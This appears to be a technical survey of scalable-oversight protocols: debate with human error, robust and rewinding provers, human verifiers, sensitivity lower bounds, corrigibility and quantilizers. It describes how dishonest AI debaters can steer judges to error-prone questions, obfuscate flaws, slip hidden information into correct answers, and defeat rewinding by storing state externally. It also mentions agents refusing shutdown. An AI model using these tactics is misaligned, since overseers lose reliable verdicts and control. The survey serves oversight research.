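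Even an unlimited Bob couldn't write R down, because R has to classify every possible question. Irving suggests using a snapshot of Bob, called Cliff, taken just after Bob has seen the claim. Whenever a question goes to the human, the protocol asks Cliff whether to reject her answer, then resets Cliff to the snapshot. Cliff's decisions therefore can't depend on how the debate has gone. The protocol can also draw questions from μ to test whether Cliff rejects more than a fraction ε of them. But Cliff must have worked out the objections before the debate begins. Irving considers building Cliff up gradually during the debate, but different branches of the argument can lead to the same question, so he sees no simple way to divide the allowance among the branches.

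### Natural and induced questions

Suppose one clause in 200 contains an exception to an exception, and the lawyer misreads all of these and nothing else. Her error rate on ordinary contracts is 0.5%, below a 1% cap. But a debater who wants to defend a bad contract can steer the argument to one of these clauses every time. Irving therefore distinguishes the *natural* distribution (the questions people normally receive) from the *induced* distribution (the questions that reach the human once the debaters have learned to play well). Most of the induced questions could be among the few natural questions that people get wrong.

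*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that when AI agents do alignment research, optimisation pressure concentrates their mistakes among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch. Training that penalises only the mistakes reviewers notice would leave the others uncorrected.

The protocol uses μ twice, once in the assumption about the lawyer and once to limit Bob. If every debate ends at an exception to an exception and ε is 1%, the choice of distribution has these effects:

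| Lawyer's errors measured on | Bob's allowance measured on | Result |
|---|---|---|
| natural questions | natural questions | The assumption holds and Bob can correct every misreading. But he can rewrite any answer that a debate reaches, so true claims can lose too. |
| natural questions | induced questions | The assumption holds, but Bob can correct only 1% of the answers that debates reach, so false claims can win. |
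| induced questions | induced questions | Bob's allowance would match the assumed errors, but the assumption is false, because the lawyer gets every one of these questions wrong. |

Irving points out that designers can always find the induced distribution by observing the trained debaters, but may not know the natural one. They could therefore sample questions from real debates and check the lawyer's answers, but they would have to repeat this whenever further training changed how the debaters argue.

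### Whether anyone can choose ε

The cryptographer Wei Dai raised two objections in a comment on Irving's post. One is that nobody can verify ε by experiment, because many of the questions we most want to ask people have no known right answers to check theirs against.

Irving replied that more resources sometimes produce more accurate answers. A team of experts with plenty of time could re-examine a sample of the lawyer's answers. If they agreed with her on 300 questions drawn at random from μ, an error rate above 1% would be unlikely. This check requires knowing μ, which Irving admits is hard, and it misses any errors that the experts share.

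Irving's other suggestion is to raise ε until the system stops making useful progress, for example on AI safety research, and then lower it a little. He concedes that this option "isn't amazing". It gives as much protection as the task allows, but it provides no evidence that people's error rate is below the chosen ε.

Dai's other objection is that Bob may be able to rewrite every answer that matters. He imagines replacing the human with an oracle that knows whether any given program eventually halts. The debate is about one program T, and μ is the uniform distribution over programs. The answers relevant to T are a tiny fraction of the total, so Bob can rewrite all of them. Alice then has a very hard time unless she can settle the question without the oracle.

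The contract example has the same problem. Suppose μ is uniform over an archive of a million contracts with 400 clauses each. With ε = 1%, Bob can rewrite every answer about any 10,000 contracts, so Alice can't get a single contract approved on the basis of the lawyer's readings. If approval requires every clause to pass, ε has to be below 1 in 400 million to stop Bob from rewriting one decisive answer, which means assuming that the lawyer makes no errors anywhere in the archive.

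Claims that draw on evidence from the whole distribution are less vulnerable to wrong answers. If the lawyer passes 70% of the archive's clauses, Bob can reduce this to 69%, but the claim that she passes at least 60% still holds. A designer could define μ more narrowly, as the 400 clauses of the contract under dispute. A 1% allowance would then cover only four clauses, but a single wrong answer can defeat an approval that requires all 400 to pass. Irving's reply to Dai addresses how to set ε, but not which important claims have arguments that survive wrong answers.

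Another commenter, Roger Dearnaley, wanted a much richer theory of human error. People make more mistakes when they are tired, rushed or manipulated, and manipulation pushes their errors in a particular direction. Irving's assumption restricts only the total amount of error, so it allows such patterns but doesn't use them. A model of when people err could justify a smaller allowance for Bob, but it would require more assumptions about people.

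### Robust computations and a single prover

Bob's power to rewrite answers is useful only if he wants to defeat false claims. Chen and colleagues remove the need for an opponent by assuming that the procedure M is *robust*, meaning that its output stays the same when a small fraction of the answers it receives from the oracle change. A single prover can then convince the verifier of M(H), so the guarantee doesn't depend on a second AI system's willingness to object.

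Chen and colleagues also use the letter ε for this fraction, but this report calls it η to distinguish it from Irving's ε. Irving's ε limits how often H is wrong over a distribution of questions, while η is the share of answers within one run of M that could change without changing the verdict. A large η doesn't imply that H is usually right. If M takes the majority of 1,000 answers and 900 of them are yes, η is close to 40%, even if all 900 are mistaken.

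If the lawyer gets at most a share η of M's questions wrong, then M(H) is the verdict that correct answers would have produced. But a limit on her error rate over a broader distribution of questions doesn't guarantee this, since M's questions may all be among those she gets wrong.

Suppose M(H) is "no" and the prover claims "yes". To support the claim, the prover needs a record of M's questions and H's answers that leads to "yes". If η is 1%, more than 1% of the answers in any such record must be false. The verifier picks 300 entries at random and puts their questions to the human. The probability that all 300 answers are genuine is less than

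0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049,

so the verifier catches the lie with about 95% probability. The number of checks depends on η and not on the length of the record, so 300 would also be enough for a record with a million answers.

Spot checks alone don't make a protocol, because the verifier also has to know that the record leads to the claimed verdict and contains the questions M would really ask. When all of M's questions are fixed in advance, the main protocol works as follows:

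1. The prover runs M and compiles the record.
2. Prover and verifier carry out an *interactive proof of proximity*. This is an interactive proof in which the verifier reads only a few entries of a long input, and it reliably rejects only inputs that are far from every acceptable one. It ends with a list of entries for the verifier to read.
3. The prover sends those entries, and the verifier checks each answer by asking H.
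4. In an ordinary interactive proof, the prover shows that the questions in those entries are the ones M would ask.

The weak guarantee in step 2 is enough because M is robust. If M(H) is "no", the true record differs in more than a share η of its entries from every record that leads to "yes". Step 4 can use ordinary interactive proofs because M can work out these questions without consulting H.

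M may instead choose later questions based on earlier answers, as when it asks a follow-up only about clauses that the lawyer finds ambiguous. In that case, Chen and colleagues divide the questions into levels, with each question depending only on answers from earlier levels, and repeat the proof of proximity for each level. The prover has to send checksums of the whole record at the start, so that it can't use different versions of the record for different levels. The number of questions to the human grows in proportion to the number of levels. A version of the proof based on cryptographic hashing avoids this growth, but it is secure only against provers limited to polynomial time.

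### Which procedures are robust

Chen and colleagues consider robustness a natural requirement when the oracle is a person. People make mistakes, so a verdict that depends on every answer being right is of little use. They suggest achieving robustness through redundancy, such as majority votes.

This doesn't work for the contract. If M queries each of the 400 clauses once and requires them all to pass, one changed answer reverses an approval. Suppose M instead queries k people about each clause and takes the majority. It collects 400 × k answers, but a prover can hide a bad clause by falsifying only about k/2 of them, which is 1/800 of the total however large k is. The verifier would need about 2,400 random checks to catch the lie with 95% probability, while the lawyer could read the whole contract by checking 400 clauses.

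Different questions can make M more robust. The questions could be whether each of many randomly chosen halves of the contract contains a bad clause. With a single bad clause, about half of the answers would be yes. If M rejects the contract when more than a quarter of the answers are yes, it tolerates changes to almost a quarter of them, and 11 checks are enough for 95%. But each check requires the lawyer to read 200 clauses, so 11 checks require 2,200 readings.

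These attempts suggest that robustness suits some tasks much better than others, though they don't prove that no procedure would work. Robustness fits verdicts that rest on many pieces of evidence, such as whether a large collection of contracts is mostly clear. When a single flaw decides the outcome, as in the contract, a second debater who can name the flaw is much more useful. M has to be restricted in any case, because Barbara, Chiesa and Guan proved that no single-prover protocol of this kind works for every computation with an oracle.

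The prover also has to predict H very accurately. Chen and colleagues' verifier rejects if any answer it checks is wrong. An honest prover that mispredicts the lawyer on one question in a thousand would fail at least one of 300 random checks about 26% of the time. A lawyer who answers the same question differently on different days causes the same problem, since the protocol treats H as a fixed function. A verifier could allow a few mismatches, but it would need more checks to distinguish them from a lie.

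### Rewinding the prover

The full record of a large computation is too long for the verifier even to receive, so the prover keeps it. A dishonest prover could then change the record after hearing which entries the verifier wants to see. Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026) prevent this in *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* without checksums or cryptography, relying instead on the fact that whoever runs an AI model can save its state and restore it later.

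The verifier saves the prover's state just after the prover has fixed its record. The verifier then requests one entry, restores the saved state, and requests the next. Each reply can depend only on the saved state and the current request, so all the replies must come from one fixed record. Brown-Cohen and colleagues use separate copies of the debaters for a similar purpose, and Irving resets Cliff for the same reason.

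The prover encodes its record with an error-correcting code, which makes any two different records disagree in many places. The verifier can therefore confirm from a few entries that the record leads to the claimed verdict. It then checks a sample of the oracle's answers, as in the 300-check example. The number of questions to the human is proportional to 1/η, even if M chooses later questions based on earlier answers. The honest prover's work grows only linearly with the size of the computation. The proof holds against provers with unlimited computing power, but only if rewinding erases everything they have learned. Guan and colleagues stress that the guarantee fails if the prover can store information anywhere the verifier doesn't reset. An AI agent that can write to a shared file or send messages over a network could do this.

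Guan and colleagues tested the protocol on MNIST, a standard collection of images of handwritten digits, using a classifier as the oracle instead of a person. The classifier receives six non-zero pixels of an image and predicts the digit. It is right for 59.4% of random selections of pixels. M gives the classifier many such selections from one image and checks whether a majority of its predictions match a proposed digit. The number of selections ranged from 256 to about 67 million.

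For each image they chose the number of checks t so that a lie would escape the sampling with probability at most 2⁻⁴¹, which requires

(1 − η)^t ≤ 2⁻⁴¹.

The median η was between 0.30 and 0.32. With η = 0.31, the formula gives 77 checks. The median number of questions to the classifier stayed between 74 and 80 at every size. At the largest size, M asked about 840,000 times as many questions as the verifier. At that size, the verifier took 12% as long as running M directly, while the prover took about 60 times as long. Running M directly was unusually fast here because it only looked up stored guesses. If a person had to answer each question, the number of questions would matter far more than these computing times.

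Guan and colleagues present this as a proof of concept and acknowledge its limits. They used 50 images for which M, run with 256 selections, accepted the correct digit and had an η of at least 1/8, so the experiment doesn't show how often real tasks are robust. They also chose the pixels at random, whereas debaters would have chosen them to mislead the classifier. A verifier that needs only the majority answer doesn't need a prover, since it could estimate that answer by sampling about as many guesses itself. The protocol is useful when M processes the answers in more complicated ways or uses them to choose further questions, but the experiment included no such task.

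The verifier also needs a value for η before it can set the number of answers to check. Guan and colleagues calculated η by counting all the classifier's guesses, which is the work the protocol is supposed to save. If 80% of people's answers agree, η is about 30%, but if only 51% agree, it is about 1% and the same level of security takes roughly 2,800 checks. In practice, someone would need a reason to believe beforehand that the result won't be close.

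### A person who carries out the checks

In all these protocols, the verifier is a program that never makes a mistake, and people only answer its questions. In the reviews that Zhang and colleagues study, the person herself is the verifier and can get a check wrong. Their guarantee requires two bounds for each round m:

- q_m is the highest probability that a false claim passes the check when she carries it out correctly.
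- c_m is the lowest probability that she carries out the check correctly.

A false claim fails a round at least when she does the check properly and the check exposes the problem. This has probability at least c_m(1 − q_m), so the probability that a false claim passes is at most

q̄_m = 1 − c_m(1 − q_m).

The formula assumes the worst case, that every check she gets wrong lets a false claim through. For example, if a correct check catches a false claim half the time and she carries out 98% of checks correctly, then q̄ = 1 − 0.98 · 0.5 = 0.51.

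The protocol keeps a score that starts at 1. Each passed check multiplies the score by 1/q̄_m, and a failed check ends the review with a rejection. The reviewer accepts the claim if the score reaches 1/δ before she runs out of rounds, where δ is the acceptable probability of accepting a false claim. When the claim is false, the score's expected value never rises, because each check multiplies the score by 1/q̄_m with probability at most q̄_m and otherwise reduces it to zero. Because such a score starts at 1 and is never negative, it reaches 1/δ with probability at most δ. If δ is 1/20, for example, it reaches 20 with probability at most 1/20. Zhang and colleagues' first theorem follows, which states that the reviewer accepts a false claim with probability at most δ, whatever strategy the model uses.

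Their second theorem concerns true claims. If an honest model gives an adequate answer in round m with probability at least a_m, and K successful rounds are enough to reach the threshold, she accepts a true claim with probability at least

a₁c₁ · a₂c₂ · … · a_K c_K.

More checks give better protection against false claims, but each one is another chance for a true claim to fail. With q̄ = 0.51 and δ = 5%, she needs five checks, since 0.51⁵ is about 0.035. If the model always answers adequately, she accepts a true claim with probability at least 0.98⁵, or about 0.904. A sixth check would lower this bound to about 0.886. If she also wants to accept at least 90% of true claims, five is the only number of checks for which the bounds meet both targets.

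The bounds are useless for the contract. If one of the 400 clauses is bad and she checks a randomly chosen clause in each round, q is 399/400 and she needs about 1,220 checks. With c = 0.98, the guaranteed probability of accepting a sound contract is less than one in a billion. For the guarantee to reach 90%, she could get at most about one check in 11,600 wrong. Zhang and colleagues find a similar problem in their conference-schedule example, which needs more checks than the review's budget allows.

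Zhang and colleagues also give an example in which several small checks work better than one large one. Suppose a model claims that a matrix C is the product of A and B. The reviewer can multiply A and B herself, which would expose any error if she made no mistakes. Or she can use Freivalds' method, which multiplies both sides of the claimed equation by a random vector and compares the results. A wrong product passes this test at most half the time. In the example, she does the full multiplication correctly with probability 0.938, so the bound on false acceptance is 6.2%, which misses a 5% target. With the same total effort, five random tests lower the bound to 3.3% and accept a correct product with probability at least 0.911. But these figures depend on assumptions about how demanding each task is. If the full multiplication is half as demanding as assumed, it also meets the targets for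 both false acceptance and accepting correct products.

The example uses a simple model in which a person's reliability rises with effort and expertise and falls with the mental load of the check. This is a small step towards the richer theory of error that Dearnaley wanted, but Zhang and colleagues offer the model only as an illustration.

The theorems allow errors in different rounds to depend on each other, but c_m has to hold whatever has happened earlier in the review, including unnoticed mistakes. This excludes the lawyer who misunderstands a clause for a whole week, because after she misreads it once, her next reading is certain to be wrong too. The bound must also hold for whatever answer the model has just given, including one designed to confuse her. It is therefore a much stronger assumption than Irving's cap on average errors. It covers the questions that a dishonest model steers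 her towards, but testing her on ordinary questions can't establish it.

The model's answers can also lead her to ask questions that are unlikely to expose a false claim. Zhang and colleagues address this by making each round a standard random check with a fixed probability λ and letting her choose questions based on the conversation otherwise. If the random check catches a false claim with probability at least ρ, then q = 1 − λρ is a valid bound even if her other questions catch nothing. With λ = 1/2, she can pursue her suspicions in half of the rounds but needs about twice as many rounds as with random checks alone.

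The structure of a task can determine q, as it does for Freivalds' test, but only evidence about people can justify c. Zhang and colleagues' simulations provide no such evidence, because they use a second language model in place of the human verifier.

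## Proved limits of treating the human as a black box

Barbara, Chiesa and Guan proved in 2025 that no single-prover protocol works efficiently for every computation that consults an oracle, so these protocols need some restriction, such as robustness. Chen and colleagues explain the intuition with a computation in which an oracle gives random answers to many questions, and the result is right only if every answer is. The verifier has to check all the answers, so the prover saves it no work.

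Talking with the prover doesn't help the verifier, because the prover can act as if it were dealing with a different human. Suppose M approves the contract if the lawyer passes all 400 clauses, and the real lawyer would reject only clause 212. A dishonest prover can send the same messages an honest one would send about an imaginary lawyer who passes clause 212 and otherwise gives the same answers. The verifier can tell the two lawyers apart only by asking about clause 212. The bad clause could be anywhere, so the verifier has to ask about nearly all of them to be confident of finding it.

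A second prover gets around this by naming clause 212. But it has to know where the flaw is, and it may not.

### Obfuscated arguments

In Irving and colleagues' debate about the number of primes below a million, debater B wins by pointing to the half of the range where debater A's count is wrong. Debaters with unlimited computing power can always do this, but a debater with limited power may know that the total is wrong without knowing which half is wrong.

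Suppose N is a 617-digit number, the product of two large primes. A fast test shows that N isn't prime but doesn't reveal the factors. A claims that N is prime anyway, and splits the claim into two statements, that N has no factor in the lower half of the range up to its square root and that it has none in the upper half. One of these statements is false. If B could always tell which, about 1,000 rounds of halving would lead to a factor of N, and nobody knows how to factor numbers of this size in a reasonable time. If B guesses in each round, it will almost certainly end up attacking a true statement, and A wins.

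In 2020, Beth Barnes described the *obfuscated arguments problem*, in which a dishonest debater splits an easy question into parts so hard that an honest opponent can't find the flaw, even if both know there is one. The judge can't just believe an opponent who says some step is wrong but can't identify it, because a dishonest opponent could say the same about a long argument that is correct. According to *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, obfuscation emerged naturally in Barnes's experiments, so training might well produce it too.

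Doubly-efficient debate avoids the problem by requiring debater A to write out the complete argument. This excludes arguments too long to write down, which researchers originally hoped debate would also cover.

### Estimating instead of pointing

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* keeps the short, recursive form of debate but no longer requires the opponent to find the flaw:

1. Alice, the prover, splits her claim into subclaims.
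2. Bob, the estimator, gives each subclaim a probability of being true.
3. Alice picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high or too low.
4. The debate continues on that subclaim in the same way, until it reaches one that a person can judge.

Now Alice has to find an error in Bob's probabilities, and Bob wins if neither of them can find one. In the factoring example, Bob can give each of the two statements a probability of 1/2. Both numbers are wrong, since one statement is true and the other false. But Alice doesn't know the factors either, so she can't say which number is too high, and on average she gains nothing by guessing.

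The proof constructs Bob by playing Alice repeatedly against herself, which yields probabilities that she can't distinguish from the truth. Bob needs only a little more computing power than Alice. However, the construction works only after Alice's strategy is fixed, so the theorem describes a *Stackelberg equilibrium*, in which one player commits to a strategy and the other responds. The guarantee also holds only on average over a distribution of questions, so Alice could still win with false claims on a small share of them.

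Bob's new freedom also lets him cast doubt on true claims. Suppose all 400 clauses are good, but Bob gives each a 399/400 probability of being good. His numbers describe a contract with exactly one bad clause in an unknown place, which M would reject. Alice can object only that some probability should be 1 instead of 0.9975, and an error this small is too hard to prove, so the protocol rejects a sound contract.

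The theorem excludes such cases by requiring *stability*, which means that small changes in the subclaims' probabilities don't have a large effect on the truth of the original claim. Alice needs only one stable way of splitting her claim, but there may be none. In that case, an honest Alice may lose, but an honest Bob still wins on average against false claims. The paper therefore describes stability as necessary for usefulness but not for safety.

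An earlier version of the paper defined the stability condition with conditional probabilities, which made its main theorem wrong. The revision of July 2026 uses marginal probabilities instead. If exactly one of 400 clauses is bad, and it is equally likely to be any of them, each clause has a marginal probability of 399/400 of being good. But the conditional probability that the last clause is good, given that the other 399 are, is 0.

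### Sensitivity as a number

Li and colleagues show that stability is equivalent to a bound on *fractional block sensitivity* (ρ) and use ρ to design a simpler protocol. The quantity comes from query complexity, the study of how much of its input an algorithm has to read.

Their example is a claim in social science, that a certain statistical assumption is justified. People have agreed to accept it if a majority of the papers in the field are correct and support it. Alice says that 2/3 of the papers do. If the claim is false, at most half of them do, so she is wrong about at least 1/6 of all papers. Bob picks at random one of the papers that she counts as support, and finds a false one with probability at least

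(1/6) / (2/3) = 1/4.

Here ρ is 4, the inverse of Bob's chance. Now suppose Alice counts 50 papers out of 99. One false paper among the 50 would overturn the majority. If Bob picks one of the 50 at random, he finds the false one with probability 1/50, so ρ is 50, and he has to check all 50 to be sure.

The general definition covers any rule that combines answers to subclaims into a verdict. A *sensitive block* is a set of Alice's answers that reverses the verdict if all of them change together. Give each answer i a weight tᵢ of at least 0, chosen so that the weights in every sensitive block add up to at least 1. Then ρ is the smallest possible total weight:

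ρ = min Σ tᵢ, subject to Σ tᵢ ≥ 1 over the answers in each sensitive block.

This is a *linear program*, a problem in which one minimises a sum subject to linear constraints. It gives these values:

| Alice's answers | Changes that reverse the verdict | Weight of each | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 66 of 99 papers support the claim | any 17 of the 66 | 1/17 | 3.9 |
| 50 of 99 papers support the claim | any 1 of the 50 | 1 | 50 |
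| all 99 papers support the claim | any 50 of the 99 | 1/50 | 1.98 |
| all 400 clauses are good, and all must be | any 1 of the 400 | 1 | 400 |

With 2/3 support, ρ approaches 4 as the number of papers grows.

Stability depends on the same number. If 66 of 99 papers support the claim, an estimator who wants to deny it must suppose that at least 17 of them don't. His probability for at least one paper is off by 17/66, or about 26%, which is large enough for an honest Alice to expose. In the contract example, he needs an error of only 1/400.

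Chen and colleagues' robustness is a special case. If a verdict stays the same when a share η of the answers is changed, then ρ is at most 1/η. But ρ can be much smaller, because Bob can concentrate on the answers that matter. Suppose M asks 400 questions, but its verdict depends only on the majority of five answers, all of which are yes. Three false answers would reverse the verdict. Checking one of the 400 answers at random finds a false one with probability 3/400. The linear program puts all the weight on the five answers that affect the verdict, which raises the probability to 3/5.

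### The protocol and its cost

Before the debate starts, everybody agrees on the rule for combining answers and on a limit for ρ. At each level, the debate proceeds as follows:

1. Alice splits the current claim into q subclaims and answers yes or no to each. If the rule doesn't turn these answers into the answer she is defending, she loses.
2. Bob solves the linear program. If ρ is above the limit, Alice loses because her argument is too sensitive.
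3. Otherwise Bob picks a subclaim at random, with probabilities proportional to the weights, and Alice has to defend her answer to it at the next level.

After d levels, the human H answers the remaining subclaim, and Alice wins if her answer is the same. (This d is the depth of the debate and has nothing to do with the d in doubly-efficient debate.)

To prove this, suppose Alice is defending a wrong answer. If all her answers to the subclaims were right, the rule would have produced the right answer, so some of them are wrong. Correcting all the wrong ones would reverse the verdict, so together they form a sensitive block. The block has weight at least 1 out of a total of at most ρ, so Bob picks a wrong answer with probability at least 1/ρ. After d levels, Alice is still defending a wrong answer, or has already lost, with probability at least 1/ρ^d.

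With 99 subclaims at each level, a tree of depth 3 has 99³ = 970,299 final questions. If ρ is 4, a single debate exposes a false claim with probability at least 1/4³ = 1/64. Running 191 debates raises this to 95%, and each debate takes one human answer. An honest Alice wins every debate, so repeating debates doesn't make a true claim more likely to be rejected.

The saving depends on how clear the evidence is. If every majority is 50 out of 99, ρ³ is 125,000. The saving also depends on depth. At ten levels, ρ = 4 gives more than a million, while unanimous answers at every level would give about 930.

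Bob only needs to understand the structure of Alice's argument well enough to calculate the weights. He doesn't have to know which of her answers are wrong, so she gains nothing by hiding a flaw where neither of them can find it. The calculation can be hard, since q answers can have up to 2^q sensitive blocks. For majorities, symmetry gives the solution at once, and Li and colleagues assume the rule is simple.

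The guarantee is stronger than that of prover-estimator debate because it holds for each question, not just on average. Honesty is also a *dominant strategy*, meaning an honest debater has one way of playing that works whatever the other debater does. Li and colleagues expect this to make training more stable, but their paper contains no experiments.

An honest Alice must be able to solve every subclaim she uses, and H must be able to answer the last one. The rule must also ensure that if the subclaims have the stated answers, the main claim has the answer inferred from them. Li and colleagues assume that people can easily verify this, and they allow the rule to refuse splits that are hard to assess. Their assumption concerns human judgment outside the oracle.

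Li and colleagues argue that the limit on ρ is natural because an argument that relies on many fuzzy judgments shouldn't fail when one of them changes. The limit is reasonable for a literature review, but it excludes the contract. It would also exclude many safety claims. A program is safe only if none of its parts does serious harm, so a claim that it is safe is sensitive to every part, however carefully Alice presents it.

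### The matching lower bound

No protocol can do much better if its only access to the human is through queries. Li and colleagues prove this for a checker that has more help than a real judge. The checker combines the judge with an honest Bob, sees the whole tree of subclaims, and can communicate with Alice without limit. It can ask H up to m questions, choosing each based on earlier answers.

Suppose the sensitivity is at least ρ at every point in the tree. Then for any such checker there is another human, H′, for whom the correct verdict is the opposite, although the checker's probability of accepting the claim differs between H and H′ by at most m/ρ^d. A checker that errs with probability at most ε for every human therefore needs

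m ≥ (1 − 2ε) · ρ^d.

With ρ = 4, d = 3 and ε = 5%, it needs at least 58 questions. The protocol above uses 191 debates, about three times as many, so it is close to the best possible.

The proof constructs H′ in the same way as the imaginary lawyer who passes clause 212. It works out how likely the checker is to ask H each question, finds a sensitive block that the checker is unlikely to query, and reverses H's answers there. The definition of ρ ensures that such a block exists.

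Splitting the contract differently doesn't help. If Alice repeatedly divides 512 clauses in half, she claims only that both halves are good at each step, so ρ is 2. But the debate needs nine levels, and 2⁹ is 512, so the bound again rises to the number of clauses.

The lower bound counts Bob's questions as well as the judge's, so it is consistent with doubly-efficient debate, where the judge asks the lawyer about a single clause. In the black-box model, Bob can learn how the lawyer would answer only by querying H, which for an AI system means predicting a person's answer. In doubly-efficient debate, he may have to do this for every clause before he can name the bad one. Li and colleagues note that this approach would reduce the judge's queries to one in their setting too, but the running time would still grow like q^d. The bound therefore limits what debaters can do with a reasonable amount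 of computing, but it doesn't show that people would have to answer ρ^d questions themselves.

The theorem assumes that the final questions are all different. If they were all the same, a single answer would settle the debate. The bound is also specific to a given tree, and the same claim may have another decomposition with a lower ρ. Under these assumptions, the bound holds for every tree, which is stronger than showing that some unusual tree is hard.

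### What structure could help

Li and colleagues conclude that debate can cover more problems only if researchers relax the black-box assumption. They consider it implausible that anyone could read the "code" of human judgment, as the methods behind IP = PSPACE would require. They leave open whether a weaker assumption would be enough, or whether a protocol could use the limits on Alice's computing power.

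The lower bound shows that such an assumption must exclude H′, a human who agrees with the real one, H, almost everywhere and differs only where the checker is unlikely to look. The black-box model allows H′ as readily as H because an oracle can be any function. But a real person's answers are connected, so a lawyer who read clause 212 differently would probably also give different answers about what it means for the client.

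Chen and colleagues' *low-degree* oracle is an extreme case of such connections. They assume that the oracle's answers are the values of a polynomial over a finite field, and that its degree is small compared with the number of possible questions. Two different polynomials of degree 1,000 agree in at most 1,000 points, so in a field with a billion elements they differ at a random point with a probability of at least 0.999999. Changing one answer therefore requires changing nearly all the others, so a single random query is enough to detect a change.

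Like the imaginary clause (37, 58), most points of the field don't correspond to a question a lawyer could answer, so somebody would first have to find her polynomial. Chen and colleagues see their result as a first step towards oracles that a simple machine-learning model can learn. Such oracles describe a person more realistically, but the theorem doesn't cover them.

The lawyer's judgment might instead have a more familiar structure and depend on only a few features of a clause. Suppose five yes-or-no features, such as whether the clause limits liability or refers to foreign law, decide whether she passes it. There are then only 2⁵ = 32 kinds of clause, so 32 answers, one for each kind, are enough to judge a contract of any length, even though a single bad clause still makes the whole contract unacceptable.

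This is again a human model, though a modest one. It assumes that she treats similar clauses alike, but nothing about her hidden preferences or how often she is right. A designer could test it by showing her pairs of clauses that share all five features. If she treated both clauses alike in all of 300 randomly chosen pairs, the model would probably fail for fewer than 1% of pairs. But a dishonest Alice who can influence the wording will look for a clause in which a sixth feature matters, and a random test provides little evidence about such clauses. The assumed structure has to hold for the questions that debaters choose, as does Irving's cap on human errors.

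### Questions that stay undecidable

The limits so far concern how hard it is to check a finite argument. Other safety questions can't be decided by any general procedure. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, studies *corrigibility*, which means roughly that an agent accepts correction and shutdown without trying to prevent them. Nayebi proves that if an attacker can modify the agent in any way, no algorithm can decide, for every possible modified agent, whether it will ever violate corrigibility. The proof uses the *halting problem*, the question of whether a given program ever stops, which no algorithm can decide in all cases.

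Letting the algorithm consult a human, H, doesn't remove the obstacle if the agents can consult H too. Suppose a checker C can ask H anything and always predicts correctly whether an agent will ever refuse a shutdown order. One can then write an agent that runs C on its own program, refuses if C predicts obedience, and obeys if C predicts refusal, so C is wrong about this agent. The argument relativises, meaning that it works for every function H, because it doesn't depend on H's answers.

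A hypothetical human who knew which ordinary programs halt could settle such questions only for agents that can't consult her. Nayebi also proves that the problem recurs at every level of the *arithmetical hierarchy*, a classification of undecidable questions in which each higher level corresponds to having an oracle for harder questions.

This limit matters less in practice than the lower bound on debate, because it concerns arbitrary agents over unlimited time. Nayebi shows that a randomised algorithm can certify in polynomial time that an agent is safe over a fixed number of steps. Designers can also restrict themselves to agents whose behaviour is easy to analyse. The theorem mainly shows that they can't build an arbitrary agent and rely on a general test afterwards, even with a perfectly wise person to help.

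Nayebi proposes a restricted design of this kind, in which an agent has five separate objectives and gives the greatest weight to deferring to the human. In a version of the off-switch game, the agent always waits for the human's decision, however often she errs, because the top objective directly rewards waiting. This guarantee of obedience can treat her as a black box, but it doesn't ensure that the outcome is good for her. Nayebi proves that an agent can satisfy the one-round conditions for corrigibility and still do harm on average, or do good on average and violate them. To prove that his own agent benefits her on average, he assumes that shutting down does no harm on average. He also needs an assumption about her behaviour, that she is *vigilant*, meaning that she switches the agent off whenever shutdown looks better to her given what she has seen and been told.

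### What the judge learns besides the verdict

The theorems on debate guarantee a correct verdict but do not cover the conversation's other effects on its reader. Holland and colleagues study a debater that pursues a second goal while keeping its performance on the official task acceptable. It can do this by slightly biasing the probabilities it reports, or by choosing among correct answers to suit that goal.

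They illustrate this with a search problem. The task is to find any one of 4m marked entries in a list with two halves. A hidden fact decides whether 3m of the marked entries are in the left half and m in the right, or the other way round. A program picks entries at random until it finds a marked one, so its answer is always correct, and the hidden fact doesn't affect how long the search takes. But the entry it returns comes from the half with more marked entries with probability 3/4. If both possibilities were equally likely beforehand, someone who reads the answer learns about 0.19 bits about the hidden fact without asking for it.

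Here the information leaks by accident, but a program that favours one half on purpose can convey more while still giving only correct answers. Suppose the contract has eight bad clauses, any one of which is enough to get it rejected. The debater's choice of which clause to name can then carry up to three bits of information about something else. The choice can also affect what the lawyer thinks of the other side, even though the verdict is correct whichever clause is named. She may conclude that the other side is careless if the debater names a badly drafted clause, or dishonest if it names one that quietly shifts all the risk to her client.

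Holland and colleagues measure this effect as the *mutual information* between the hidden fact and everything the verifier sees, given the original question. This is how much, in bits, seeing the transcript reduces uncertainty about the hidden fact on average. It counts what the verifier could infer from the transcript, whether or not she notices it or interprets it correctly. They mention that one could instead measure how much her beliefs are distorted, but this would require a description of how she forms beliefs.

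Each reply from the human oracle depends only on the question. If the oracle models a lawyer, for example, nothing she reads in one round can change her answer in the next.

A designer could try to fix this by making the transcript part of the question. H could then give one answer about clause 212 alone and another after ten pages of argument about the other side's motives. But M queries H about the clause alone, so M(H) depends on the first answer, while the judge in the debate receives the second. The theorem therefore no longer guarantees that the two verdicts agree. If M's queries also include the transcripts, the verdicts can agree, but the debaters then help decide which M(H) they are computing.

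Showing each question to a new lawyer who hasn't seen the debate would protect the verdict, but not people who read the transcript later, for instance to audit the system or to decide whether to do business with the other side again. Holland and colleagues suggest restricting access to transcripts, limiting the length of debates or making debaters report their estimates less precisely. They add that each measure needs its own analysis, because it could also affect whether the verdicts are correct.

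## Proofs that use the human as a source of safe actions

Theorems that use a person only as a source of actions guarantee that the machine will do little harm that she would not have done herself. They don't require the machine to infer what she wants, so Armstrong and Mindermann's impossibility result doesn't affect them.

### Sampling from what a person might do

*New paper* (2015), an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes a system whose task is to make money on the stock market. If it only maximises profit, it has no reason to avoid causing a crash. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the institute, proposed replacing such maximisers with *quantilizers*, which choose at random among the better actions a person might take.

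Suppose the lawyer would write draft a of a contract with probability P(a). A quantilizer ranks the drafts by a score, such as how much money they save the client, and keeps the best ones until their probabilities add up to q. It picks each of these with probability Q(a) = P(a)/q and never picks any other, so Q(a) ≤ P(a)/q for every draft. Let c(a) ≥ 0 be the harm a draft does, which the score may ignore completely. Then

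Σ Q(a) · c(a) ≤ (1/q) · Σ P(a) · c(a).

The quantilizer's expected harm is at most 1/q times the lawyer's. If she writes a ruinous draft once in a million times and q is 0.01, the quantilizer picks such a draft at most once in ten thousand times. The proof uses no fact about her except her expected harm.

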